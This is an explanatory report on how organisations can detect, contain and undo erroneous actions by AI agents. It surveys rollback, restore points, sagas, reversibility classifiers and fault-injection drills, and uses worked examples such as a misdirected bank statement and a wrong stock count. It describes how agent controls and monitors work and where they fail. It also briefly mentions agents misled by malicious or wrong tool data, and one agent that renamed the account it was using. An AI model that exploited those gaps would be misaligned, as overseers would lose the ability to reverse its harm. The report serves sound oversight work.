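# Testing whether erroneous AI agent actions can be reversed

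## What does it mean to reverse an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Organisations use agents to answer customers, change records, pay invoices and run servers. An erroneous action is one the agent should not have taken, whether the cause was an ambiguous instruction, a faulty prompt, a malicious document the agent read, or overly broad permissions. Reversing the action means undoing its effects on the systems and people it reached.

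Many organisations assume they can reverse an AI agent's actions when they need to. They can test this directly by introducing an erroneous action on purpose and timing how long staff take to detect, contain and reverse it. Few organisations have published results of such tests on AI agents, so the basic concepts come mostly from guidance by vendors and government cyber agencies, and from research preprints that propose designs.

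### How a model's output changes other systems

A language model by itself produces only text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes how that text leads to action. The developer specifies which operations are available and what inputs each one takes. During a task, the model emits a structured request, called a tool call, such as one to run an email function with a certain address, subject and body. The developer's code or Anthropic's servers then run the operation and return the result to the conversation, where the model reads it and chooses the next step.

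The software that runs this loop is called the agent's harness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines it as the layer connecting a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. A tool call usually carries a credential, such as an access token. A mail server or database that accepts the credential will act on the request even if it makes no sense for the business. Some agents start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation.

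*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides the agent's loop into seven points: the agent forms a plan, retrieves context, selects a tool, generates the arguments, commits the action and receives the output, and the system then seals an audit record. At the commit, the call crosses into another system. Control software can block the call before then, but afterwards someone has to repair the other system.

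*Revisable by Design* (2026) draws the same boundary by distinguishing two states at any time *t*. The epistemic state *E* is the agent's context and accumulated information, and the world state *W* is the external changes its actions have made. Cutting off the end of the context always restores an earlier *E*, but no general operation restores an earlier *W*. Whether an earlier *W* can be restored depends on which actions produced the current one.

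Tool descriptions do little to help operators tell the cases apart. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common interface between agents and tools, a tool can carry four yes-or-no hints about whether it modifies anything, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeat call is safe, and whether it reaches external entities. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, note that such hints do not directly specify an inverse operation, the authority to restore the old state, or the period in which restoration is possible.

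### Stopping, restoring, undoing and recovering

Suppose a customer support agent emails Ms Adler's account statement to Mr Adler, an unrelated customer. Staff can respond with four operations, which people often confuse because several are called "rollback".

Stopping the agent prevents further harm. OpenAI distinguishes ending the task from revoking the authority behind it. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. An agent is contained when neither it nor its credentials, sub-agents or queued work can cause further effects. To contain this agent, staff would have to end the running task, revoke the agent's access to the mail system and clear any messages in the outgoing queue. This would prevent further effects, but Mr Adler would still have the statement.

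Restoring an earlier version of the agent changes how it will behave next. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes how to do this in its guidance page *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*. Teams that follow it keep a version history of each agent's system prompts (its standing instructions), reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries. They mark one version as the known-good baseline, because the version just before the faulty one may be only an hour old and unproven. An automated workflow restores the baseline when a person approves or when a quality metric crosses a threshold. AWS sets a target of under five minutes for the restoration and advises teams to practice the procedure every quarter.

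The five minutes measure how long it takes to restore the configuration. The AWS page has no procedure for correcting the messages the agent sent or the records it changed while the faulty version was live. AWS recommends starting a new version on 5 to 10 per cent of traffic. If the fault came from a new prompt that matched customers by surname, and the company ran it for one day on 10 per cent of 2,000 conversations, about 200 conversations would have used it. A rollback would fix later conversations but would not undo anything the agent did in those 200, including sending the Adler email.

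Restoring the agent's memory has the same limit. Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, has a function that rewinds a session to an earlier request. *ChronoMem* (2026) notes that this function covers resources the session manages but not external dependencies. Rewinding can also create a new hazard, because an agent that returns to a point before it sent the email has no memory of sending it and may send it again unless a separate record of the action survives.

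Undoing what the agent did means working on the outside systems, where exact restoration is hard. Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for it. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever restores that state must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's intervention. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A restore point, which is a saved earlier state that a system can return to, meets only the first of these requirements. Exact restoration is impossible once the email reaches Mr Adler. Waghmare and Sufi class intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message.

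Staff can still take a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the whole previous state. They can send the statement to Ms Adler, tell her what happened and ask Mr Adler to delete the message. If he has already read the message, his knowledge of her account is a residual effect, an effect of an erroneous action that remains after reversal.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers using a five-class scale from no effect to irreversible. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect and 115 as irreversible, or 57 per cent of the 203 tools with any effect. These are draft labels made with AI assistance. When one of the two authors reviewed the tools, again with AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were in a class that is harder to reverse. The counts are better evidence of how hard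 it is to classify tools than of how often real actions cannot be reversed.

The field's vocabulary blurs these distinctions. AWS uses "rollback" for an agent's configuration, while Tallam uses it for returning to a checkpoint and taking compensating actions for whatever the agent had already committed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with persistent memory, distinguishes the rollback of internal state, of a partly executed workflow and of an external effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers expose any rollback mechanism, and fewer still expose one for external effects. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also make a distinction, treating the return to known-good agent behaviour as part of resilience and reversibility after a task as part of human oversight.

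Recovering the business service means customers get answers again. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* covers automatic recovery through cutoffs that stop calls to a failing dependency, backup tools and models, and recovery time objectives (targets for how soon a service must return). AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* covers manual fallback, in which staff do the agent's work by following a runbook, a written step-by-step procedure.

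AWS does mention compensating transactions, as a feature of software that runs recovery workflows. But these workflows start when something fails, and the software registers the misdirected email as a success because the mail server accepted the message and the task finished. Clerks can answer the day's enquiries by hand, and the service can meet its recovery objective, while the statement is still in the wrong inbox. AWS's *Appendix A*, an index of 150 recommended practices for agents, has separate entries for behaviour rollback, containment, automated recovery and manual runbooks, but no entry's title mentions undoing actions that an agent has completed.

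### The reversal path

A reversal path is the six-link chain of people, permissions, tools and data that an organisation needs to undo an action's effects.

1. Notice. A person or a monitoring system has to connect a bad outcome with the agent. The first sign of the Adler email might be a puzzled reply from Mr Adler.
2. Decide. Someone with authority has to order an intervention. AWS warns that operators lose time debating when nobody has defined a trigger, and gives as an example an agent error rate above 50 per cent for 15 minutes. A single well-formed email to the wrong person would never set off that trigger.
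3. Get access. Responders need working logins, with sufficient rights, for the agent's platform and for every system it touched. Some organisations keep an emergency access account for this, a normally unused account with high privileges.
4. Stop. Responders bring the agent to containment, so that it does not repeat the error while they repair it.
5. Undo. They restore the earlier state where they can and compensate where they cannot; the technical means differ from system to system.
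6. Verify. They check that the erroneous effect is gone and that legitimate later work has survived. In Waghmare and Sufi's laboratory tests on synthetic files, putting back a saved copy of the whole file also erased later edits by another writer, in all eight cases where there were any.

The chain divides into four successive intervals. Detection time runs from the first erroneous action until someone notices it. Decision time runs from then until the order to intervene, and containment time runs from the order until containment. Reversal time runs from containment to the verified end of reversal. Getting access usually takes up part of the containment time and may also take up part of the reversal time, since the login used to stop an agent may not open the customer database.

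The path fails if any one of its six links fails. If each link worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole path would work only about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). Real links also share causes of failure. For example, one expired login can block both the stop and the undo. AWS says the most dangerous flaw in runbooks is storing them in systems that depend on the infrastructure that has failed.

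### Paper reversal paths and the exercises that test them

A paper reversal path is one that an organisation has documented but has not executed under realistic conditions. It may work, but nobody knows, because the document stays the same while logins expire, staff leave and software changes. AWS warns about its own kind of rollback that a procedure written six months ago and never run "may not work". On its runbooks page, AWS adds that untested runbooks come to contain outdated systems, wrong contacts and steps that no longer work.

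A containment exercise tests only whether staff can stop further erroneous actions. A reversal drill introduces an erroneous action and requires staff to undo its effects, which takes them through all six links of the path.

An organisation could follow much of the published advice without running a reversal drill. AWS's quarterly rollback exercise tests whether a configuration can be restored, and in its twice-yearly full drills operators carry out the manual fallback, which tests whether the service can be recovered. OpenAI advises organisations to run response drills before giving agents broad autonomy, using a compromised capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data as scenarios. Its response plan includes a recovery stage, but its checklist for testing safeguards covers whether controls prevent harm and whether responders can stop the agent or revoke its access, which a containment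 exercise could show. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come closer to recommending a reversal drill when they advise organisations to test procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise", though compromise by an attacker is only one source of erroneous actions.

A company could pass all of these exercises without ever trying to repair the damage from a misdirected email. A reversal drill based on the Adler case would send such an email to a test mailbox standing in for Mr Adler's. The company would need to define success before the drill began, and that definition could not require full restoration. At best, the outgoing queue would be empty, Ms Adler would have the right statement, the wrong recipient would have been asked to delete his copy, and there would be a written record that he may have read it.

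## By what technical means can an action be undone?

Staff can undo an action by restoring a saved copy, running an operation that reverses it, or cancelling it during a delay before it takes full effect. Where none of these is possible, they can take a compensating action. The evidence on how well these methods work for AI agents comes from laboratory experiments with synthetic files, test databases and simulated customers, mostly in papers from 2026. None of the experiments measured recovery in a working business.

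### Restore points and the stock example

Suppose a warehouse holds 100 units of a product. An agent misreads a delivery note and changes the recorded count to 60. A customer then buys 10 units, and the sales system lowers the count to 50. Staff who notice the error could restore the snapshot from before the agent's change or add 40 back to the count.

| Event | Recorded count | Units in the warehouse |
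|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 100 | 100 |
| Agent changes the count | 60 | 100 |
| Customer buys 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Correction A: restore the snapshot | 100 | 90 |
| Correction B: add back 40 | 90 | 90 |

Restoring the snapshot removes both the agent's error and the record of the sale, so the shop may later sell ten units it does not have. Adding back 40 gives the correct count of 90. Staff could also restore the snapshot and re-enter the sale from the sales log, which gives the same count if the log is complete.

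A restore point therefore works on its own only if a copy exists from before the error, the copy covers everything the agent changed, and nobody has made a legitimate change since. To add back the difference instead, staff need to know the old value as well as the new one, because they cannot tell from a log entry that reads "count set to 60" that 40 units went missing. They must also apply the correction exactly once. If a clerk had already counted the shelves and entered 90, adding 40 would produce 130. If the count of 60 had triggered an automatic order for more stock, someone would have to cancel that order separately.

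Software can check for later changes before it restores anything. Waghmare and Sufi tested a conditional update in SQLite, a small database program, which restored a saved value only if the row still held the value the agent had written. The update repaired the row when nobody else had edited it, even if someone had edited a different row. When someone had edited the same row, the update left the later value in place. In the warehouse, a rule such as "set to 100 if the count is still 60" would change nothing because the count is now 50. That would avoid erasing the sale, but a person would still have to correct the count.

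Waghmare and Sufi also tried a three-way merge on text files. This compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what. It removed the agent's edit and kept a colleague's in all four cases where the two had edited separate paragraphs. In all four cases where they had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The stock count is like the same-line edits, since the agent and the sales system changed the same value. It is easier to repair only because the sale was a subtraction, and the order of additions and subtractions does not affect the total.

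### Inverse operations

Some actions have an exact inverse. *Revisable by Design* defines an action *a* as reversible if there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that running *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

One way to undo an action is to perform the opposite action, such as unsetting a flag after setting it, or deleting a file after creating it, provided nobody has added anything to the file in between.

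Waghmare and Sufi found that common undo commands satisfy this definition only in some circumstances. In Git, a program in which software developers save changes as "commits", they tested the command that steps back by one commit. After an ordinary commit by the agent, the command restored everything they measured. When the developer was partway through merging two lines of work, it restored the files but lost Git's record of the unfinished merge. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, because it undoes only the latest commit.

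A database test had a similar result. The agent created a table, another user added a row, and the researchers then deleted the table. This erased the other user's row, yet the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so staff who checked only for that match would have approved the repair. Staff have to check that an inverse operation cancels the agent's whole effect, applies to the right action, and leaves later work intact.

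### Delaying the final effect

Undoing an action is much easier when the system has not finished carrying it out. With soft deletion, a system marks a record as hidden but keeps its contents for a set period, during which staff can restore the record by removing the mark. A mail system can similarly hold each outgoing message for a few minutes before sending it.

These delays help only if someone notices the mistake before they end and the agent lacks permission to cut them short, for example by emptying the recycle bin. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes research systems that hold back an agent's effects until a final commit. It notes that these systems can abandon an action before that commit but cannot undo effects they have already released.

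A ten-minute hold would have let staff stop the email containing the misdirected bank statement before Mr Adler received it. But if staff first learn of the error from his reply, the hold has already ended. A hold is useful only if the company has its own check that can find the error before the email is sent, such as one that compares the recipient's address with the account holder's.

Staff may also be wrong about what a system keeps. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved drafts, then used each browser's command to reopen them. Text from a plain text box came back in the Chromium and Firefox configurations they tested, but not in Safari. Text from a rich-text editor did not come back in any of them. The action was the same each time, so staff could not have known from its name alone whether they could reverse it.

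### Sagas

Many tasks change several systems, and a failure partway through leaves some changes in place. Within one database, software can wrap all the changes in a transaction, which either completes as a whole or has no effect. Transactions work badly for long jobs, because keeping one open until the job ends can slow down other users' work. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called the saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts for AI agents.

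1. The developer divides the job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ. Each step is a small transaction that takes effect as soon as it finishes.
2. For each step *T*ᵢ, the developer supplies a compensating step *C*ᵢ that offsets it.
3. The software runs the steps in order and records each one that finishes.
4. If every step finishes, the saga is complete and no compensating step runs.
5. If step *T*ₖ fails, the software runs the compensating steps for all the finished steps, starting with the most recent.

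The full sequence after a failure at step *k* is therefore:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ₋₁, *C*ₖ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Perera and colleagues describe an agent that books a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If the car booking fails, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agent creates a customer account and then places an order in it, deleting the account first could make it impossible to cancel the order.

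A saga requires a working compensating step for every step that might have to be undone, and a record of finished steps that survives the failure. The people running it must also accept that others can see and act on the intermediate results. For example, if an agent books the last hotel room and later cancels, the cancellation does not help a traveller who looked for a room in between. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes testing compensating steps in an isolated environment before a plan runs, using many generated inputs to check rules such as the conservation of amounts and inventories. A test that included a sale between the error and the repair could show that restoring the old stock count breaks such a rule.

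The classic saga, like the recovery workflows that AWS describes, starts its compensating steps only when a step fails, so it would have left the wrong stock count in place. To undo an erroneous action with these steps, an organisation needs a separate way to recognise the error and start them.

Once someone has found an error, they must decide how many steps to undo. *Revisable by Design* proposes a rule for agents whose instructions change during a task. The software finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and cannot be exactly reversed. It keeps the work before that action, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, and makes a new plan. The rule minimises the combined burden of compensation and lost work, assuming that going back further never reduces it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the rule matched the quality of starting from scratch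 while discarding 14.6 times fewer completed steps. A saga compensates for actions in reverse order, but the published pseudocode does so in their original order, which could fail when one action depends on another.

### Classifying actions by reversibility

An organisation could decide in advance which actions its agents may take, based on how hard each would be to undo. Three classifications from 2026 are attempts at this. Waghmare and Sufi label tools on the five-class scale from no effect to irreversible. *Revisable by Design* has four classes. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score too low. In all three, an action can be compensable without being exactly reversible, but the classifications differ in how they treat outsiders.

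| Classification | Classes | A message sent to an outsider | Other effects on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi | No effect; restorable; compensable; hard to recover; irreversible | Irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message | An outsider who has seen or acted on a change rules out exact restoration, but an incidental notification does not raise the class by itself |
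| *Revisable by Design* | Idempotent; reversible; compensable; irreversible | Compensable, by sending a correction | No separate rule; compensation succeeds if the result is acceptable under the new instructions |
| Kang and colleagues | Exact inverse; inverse under a condition; compensation with a loss; irreversible consumption; external side effect | Scores 0 if the tool carries the label "external side effect" | One step with an external side effect gives the whole sequence a score of 0 |

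Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy would never let an agent email the Adler statement without approval, but under *Revisable by Design*, a correction could be enough if the person giving the instructions accepts the result. That standard suits a meeting invitation with the wrong time better than a customer's bank statement, because the customer has no say in what counts as acceptable.

"Idempotent" is also a confusing label. *Revisable by Design* uses it for actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. In computing, it usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Setting the stock count to 60 is idempotent in that sense, since doing it twice still gives 60, but it is the action the warehouse needs to reverse.

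POLAR puts a classification to work before the agent acts. A person, whom Kang and colleagues call the curator, writes down how each tool can be reversed and gives each relation a confidence weight *w* between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*. An inverse that works only under a condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A compensating action scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* represents what is lost, such as a cancellation fee. The software searches for a sequence of inverse steps π and gives it the score of its weakest step:

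φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over every step *u* in π

It blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a compensating action with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 would score 0.81, so the agent could proceed.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. They tested six models in the three domains under four safety arrangements, attempting 150 runs for each combination. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 pairings of model and domain. The small model Qwen3-8B rose from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks, but the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks, where POLAR often blocked it from processing returns. Customers may legitimately want an irreversible action, and classifying an action as irreversible is not enough to show whether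 it is a mistake.

The experiment gives little evidence that POLAR's inverse sequences would work, because the software never ran them and the task score does not measure prevented harm. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools had none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 gained by the full system, which reasons about reversibility. POLAR also depends on the curator's labels, and if the curator overlooks an irreversible effect, it can let a harmful action through.

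### Robust Agent Compensation

Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) applies the saga idea to agents, which choose their steps as they go. A developer cannot write recovery code for every path an agent might take, so RAC records the path and works out the compensating steps afterwards.

1. Before each tool call, RAC writes an entry in a log. It later adds the result or marks the call as failed.
2. If a call fails for what seems a temporary reason, RAC repeats it, with pauses between attempts.
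3. If that does not work, RAC asks a language model to find another tool for the same purpose.
4. If no alternative works, RAC rebuilds the order of completed calls from the log and reverses it.
5. For each call, RAC looks for a compensating tool and takes the inputs it needs from the original call and its result. Cancelling a flight, for instance, requires the confirmation number that the booking returned.
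6. RAC runs the compensating tools and adds a report to the agent's context, so that the agent knows what has changed.

Developers can specify the pairs of tools in the agent's settings or in each tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to guess them. Perera and colleagues call RAC deterministic, but they used the model's guesses in most of their experiments.

If RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless operations, such as printing text to a screen, have no opposite, and an error each time would interrupt normal work. But a tool that sends email may have no opposite either, so a rollback could finish without an error while Ms Adler's statement remained in the wrong inbox. Perera and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest letting users decide, or asking a language model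 whether a tool has side effects.

The published algorithm has other limits. It undoes every completed action in the task, including the correct ones. If a compensating call fails, the algorithm stops and returns an error, leaving in place any earlier actions it has not yet compensated. RAC also starts mainly after failed calls and timeouts. Developers can add prompts that look for errors of meaning, but a wrong stock count would trigger a rollback only if one of those prompts caught it.

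Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent built in the LangGraph framework, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM, which uses a language model to plan a task and its compensating steps in advance. They modified SagaLLM because its released code failed when they ran it. With the Gemini 2.5 Flash model, RAC succeeded on 97 per cent of τ²-bench airline tasks and 100 per cent of retail tasks, compared with 82 and 90 per cent for the ordinary agent and 97 and 98 per cent for SagaLLM. The benchmark sometimes counts handing a customer to a human as a success, so these figures do not measure how often a system undid an action.

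On five planning tasks from another benchmark, REALM-Bench, RAC used far less time and far fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than SagaLLM. One task took RAC 15 seconds and about 10,000 tokens, while SagaLLM needed 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens. Much of this advantage came from avoiding SagaLLM's repeated planning. The ordinary agent also solved all five tasks, and on several of them it used about as much time and as many tokens as RAC.

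Perera and colleagues added their own test, which was the closest to a reversal drill. An agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. RAC left the bookings in the correct state in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. SagaLLM succeeded once in six runs, and the ordinary agent never did, with or without recovery instructions. RAC did best but still failed in four of its six runs, and the ranking is uncertain with so few runs.

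### STRATUS

*STRATUS* is a group of AI agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. Its repairs can make an outage worse, so it treats each attempt as a transaction of limited size. According to Kang and colleagues, the system saves a checkpoint, records its actions on a stack, and then measures the severity of the fault. If the attempt has made things worse, an "undo agent" reverses the actions, starting with the latest, and the other agents can try something else. The designers call this rule Transactional No-Regression.

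The method requires a working undo for every permitted repair and a measure of severity that captures the damage that matters. A cloud service produces useful signals, such as failed requests, but an incorrect stock count might produce none, because the servers would still answer requests normally with the wrong number.

According to a summary by the training site DAIR.AI Academy, *STRATUS* outperformed earlier repair agents by at least 1.5 times on benchmark suites. This figure measures how well the whole system repairs cloud faults, so it does not separately measure how often an undo worked or how completely it restored the previous state.

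### Planarian

Planarian combines restore points with compensating actions, because an agent usually changes both its own files and remote services. In Guo and colleagues' example, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the corrections in place.

Planarian requires the agent to run its local tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the computer. To create a restore point, Planarian freezes the sandbox, saves its files and running programs, and records how many remote calls the agent has made. A proxy, a program between the agent and the remote service, handles those calls. For each change to a database, the proxy saves the affected rows' old values, makes the change, and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox,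 reverses the remote changes from latest to earliest, and restores the files and programs.

Unlike RAC, Planarian refuses to run any remote call it cannot compensate for. This prevents the false success that RAC risks with email, but also stops the agent from doing any work that requires such a call. The working prototype supports only SQL database operations.

Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the remote data the agent reads or writes. This assumption is false in the stock example. Planarian would save the old count of 100 and write it back during a rollback, which would erase the customer's purchase just as restoring a full snapshot would. In a shared database, an operator would have to add a check for later changes or use a correction such as adding back 40.

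In the experiments, Planarian added 1 to 3 per cent to the time agents took on system and database administration tasks, including a coordinated recovery of local files and a remote database. It saved restore points ten times faster than a method that copied everything each time. Guo and colleagues also report that an agent playing a Mario platform game scored 15 times as high when it could return to earlier points and try again. This shows the value of repeated attempts in a game, where returning to an earlier point affects no one else.

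### What the agent remembers after a rollback

A rollback also has to leave the agent with accurate information about the current state of its environment. Planarian keeps the agent's history and adds a note about what it has restored. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's context and a controlled environment to the same checkpoint. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does the same but keeps lessons from the abandoned attempt, excluding claims about the current state that the rollback has made false. This method improved average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks of long tasks. Like AgentRewind, it needs an environment that the software can restore, which rarely includes a customer's inbox or another company's payment system.

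An agent that loses the record of a payment may pay again. Payment systems often guard against duplicates by giving each request a unique key and ignoring a second request with the same key. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that this protection can fail for AI agents. The model writes the request again after a rollback, so the wording may differ and the new key may not match the old one. The key has to come from something that stays the same across attempts, such as an invoice number.

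Wang and colleagues also used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state to just before its error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

*Always-On Agents* found some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, but a work could count towards that total by restoring only an agent's internal state, without reversing a workflow or a payment. The survey covers selected research literature, so the count does not measure how many commercial products can undo an agent's actions. According to the survey, operators of any such product must be able to trace each external effect to the internal records that authorised it.

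An example from Wang and colleagues shows what happens without such a link. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It gave the name "Alex Turner" to the account it was using, sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have let it start the task again, but the account would have kept its new name until someone found the change and reversed it.

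## How is a reversal drill designed and run?

Methods for designing a reversal drill come from government guidance on testing emergency plans, exercises in which Amazon and Google deliberately broke their own systems, and 2026 papers on laboratory experiments that feed faults to AI agents. The supplier-records drill below is an invented example of these methods.

### Origins in emergency exercises and chaos engineering

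The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006; Special Publication 800-84) explains how an organisation can check that its emergency plans for computer systems work. It distinguishes exercises, in which staff discuss or simulate a response, from tests, in which they measure whether a system or procedure works in conditions as close as possible to everyday operation. A reversal drill on live systems is a test by that definition.

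Large web companies had already begun to break their own systems on purpose. In the early 2000s Amazon started GameDay, a series of exercises that injected major failures into critical systems. Jesse Robbins, who designed it, said in a discussion published by Communications of the ACM that staff usually had a few months' warning that a data centre would fail, but did not know which one or when. His team then cut the power. Google's site reliability engineers founded a similar programme, Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Kripa Krishnan, who ran it, said in the same discussion that Google had also deliberately corrupted data on its servers, which resembles an agent's wrong update more closely than a power cut does.

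Engineers later gave the practice the name chaos engineering. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in 2019, describes an experiment in four steps:

1. Choose a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour, known as the steady state.
2. Predict that the steady state will continue in both a control group and an experimental group.
3. Introduce a realistic event, such as a server crash, to the experimental group.
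4. Try to disprove the prediction by looking for a difference between the groups.

When the fault is an agent's wrong action, the output being measured should be one that the action would change. If a company measured the share of payments that go through, an agent that overwrote suppliers' bank details would not change the figure, because payments to the wrong accounts also go through. The company would need to measure something like the number of suppliers whose bank details match the last approved change.

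Engineers can usually end the fault in a chaos experiment by reconnecting the cable or restarting the server. In a reversal drill, switching off the fault leaves the wrong records in place, and the task is to repair them.

### AWS's guidance on fault injection for agents

Applying these methods to AI agents is recent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) claims to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate language-model agents.

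AWS's *Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection experiments on agent systems at least monthly, outside production. For each scenario, the team writes down which fallback should start, how much loss of capability is acceptable and how long recovery should take. AWS warns that without these criteria, the experiment is only "an interesting demo". Teams connect the tests to their release process so that a failed test blocks a new version. Every quarter, operations staff hold a game day in a production-like environment, where they practise using their runbooks and alerts and responding under time pressure.

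AWS lists throttling (a service limiting how many requests it accepts), failed servers and broken network links as faults to inject. It considers failures of the components an agent depends on the easiest to test, because tools that return errors or time out suit standard fault injection. All these faults hinder the agent's work. But neither overwritten bank details nor the misdirected Adler email would set off a fallback.

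A company could use AWS's method with a different fault, a well-formed but wrong update, and different criteria. To pass, staff would have to correct every affected record, preserve later legitimate changes, and finish before anyone paid money into a wrong account.

INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), a column by Dave Chatterjee for a society of operations researchers, comes closer to that kind of fault. Chatterjee calls for "agentic failure drills" that simulate a misfiring agent, a poisoned input or an error spreading between agents. He wants companies to measure their actual detection and response times and to be able to show that any agent action was reversible. But his drills time how long it takes to stop the agent, so they test only containment. The column reports no results from any drill.

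### Discussion, copy or live system

A discussion exercise, which Grance and colleagues call a tabletop exercise, is the cheapest way to begin. Staff sit in a room while a facilitator describes an emergency and asks what they would do, and nobody touches a system. A test in a copy goes further, with engineers running the agent in a separate environment that has its own versions of the systems it changes, and staff carrying out the repair there. In a live exercise, the agent makes its error in the production system, but only on marked synthetic records, which the company created for the drill and can identify afterwards.

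| Link of the reversal path | Discussion exercise | Test in a copy | Live exercise on synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whether staff know which alert should appear | Whether the alert appears, if the copy includes monitoring | Whether someone on duty notices it among other work |
| Decide | Whether staff agree on who may order a stop | Little, unless the real decision-makers take part | Whether those people are reachable and willing to act |
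| Get access | Whether staff can list the logins they need | Whether the copy's logins work | Whether the production logins work |
| Stop | Whether the planned steps cover the whole agent | Whether the steps work on the copied agent | Whether they work on the real agent, its credentials and its queue |
| Undo | Whether a method exists for each effect | Whether the method works, and how fast | Whether it works with production permissions and leaves genuine records alone |
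| Verify | Whether staff know what to compare | Whether the comparison finds planted errors | Whether staff find effects that have spread to other live systems |

A discussion can quickly expose a missing step, for example when nobody in the room knows who can delay a payment run, but it cannot show that a login works. Grance and colleagues suggest allowing at least a month to plan a discussion, or three months for a large one. They suggest three to six months for a functional exercise, in which staff perform their duties in a simulated environment, and advise holding training and a discussion first.

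Staff can attempt risky repairs many times on a copy of the production system, and a copy suits any step that software can run unattended. But a copy normally has separate logins and no staff on call, so it tests the technical steps much better than the human ones. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a Communications of the ACM account of Google's exercises, warns that a sandbox's configuration may also differ significantly from production's.

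Only the live exercise can test all six links with the people, permissions and systems that a real error would involve. However, its synthetic records can't reproduce how outside parties might react, such as a supplier complaining to the press or spending money it received by mistake.

### Injecting the error

Researchers have built several tools for feeding faults to agents. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. MCP-Injector, described in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), does this for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. It inserts wrong content, delays responses and makes them badly structured. AgentChaos, described in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), changes the language model's responses. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in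 Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents.

These tools mainly test whether an agent copes with a fault. In a reversal drill, the controllers want the agent to go wrong, so they need a fault it is unlikely to recognise. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes such a fault, in which a plausible wrong answer replaces a tool's correct one without raising an error. In the supplier drill, the tool that reads suppliers' letters could return a valid bank account number that belongs to someone else.

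*AgentCheck*'s results suggest that bad data often causes agents to make errors. Five agent configurations averaged between 8.6 and 10 passes out of 10 on each type of tool-execution fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 on each type of data-quality fault. A drill that relies on bad data might still leave nothing to reverse about half the time, because the agent handles the data correctly.

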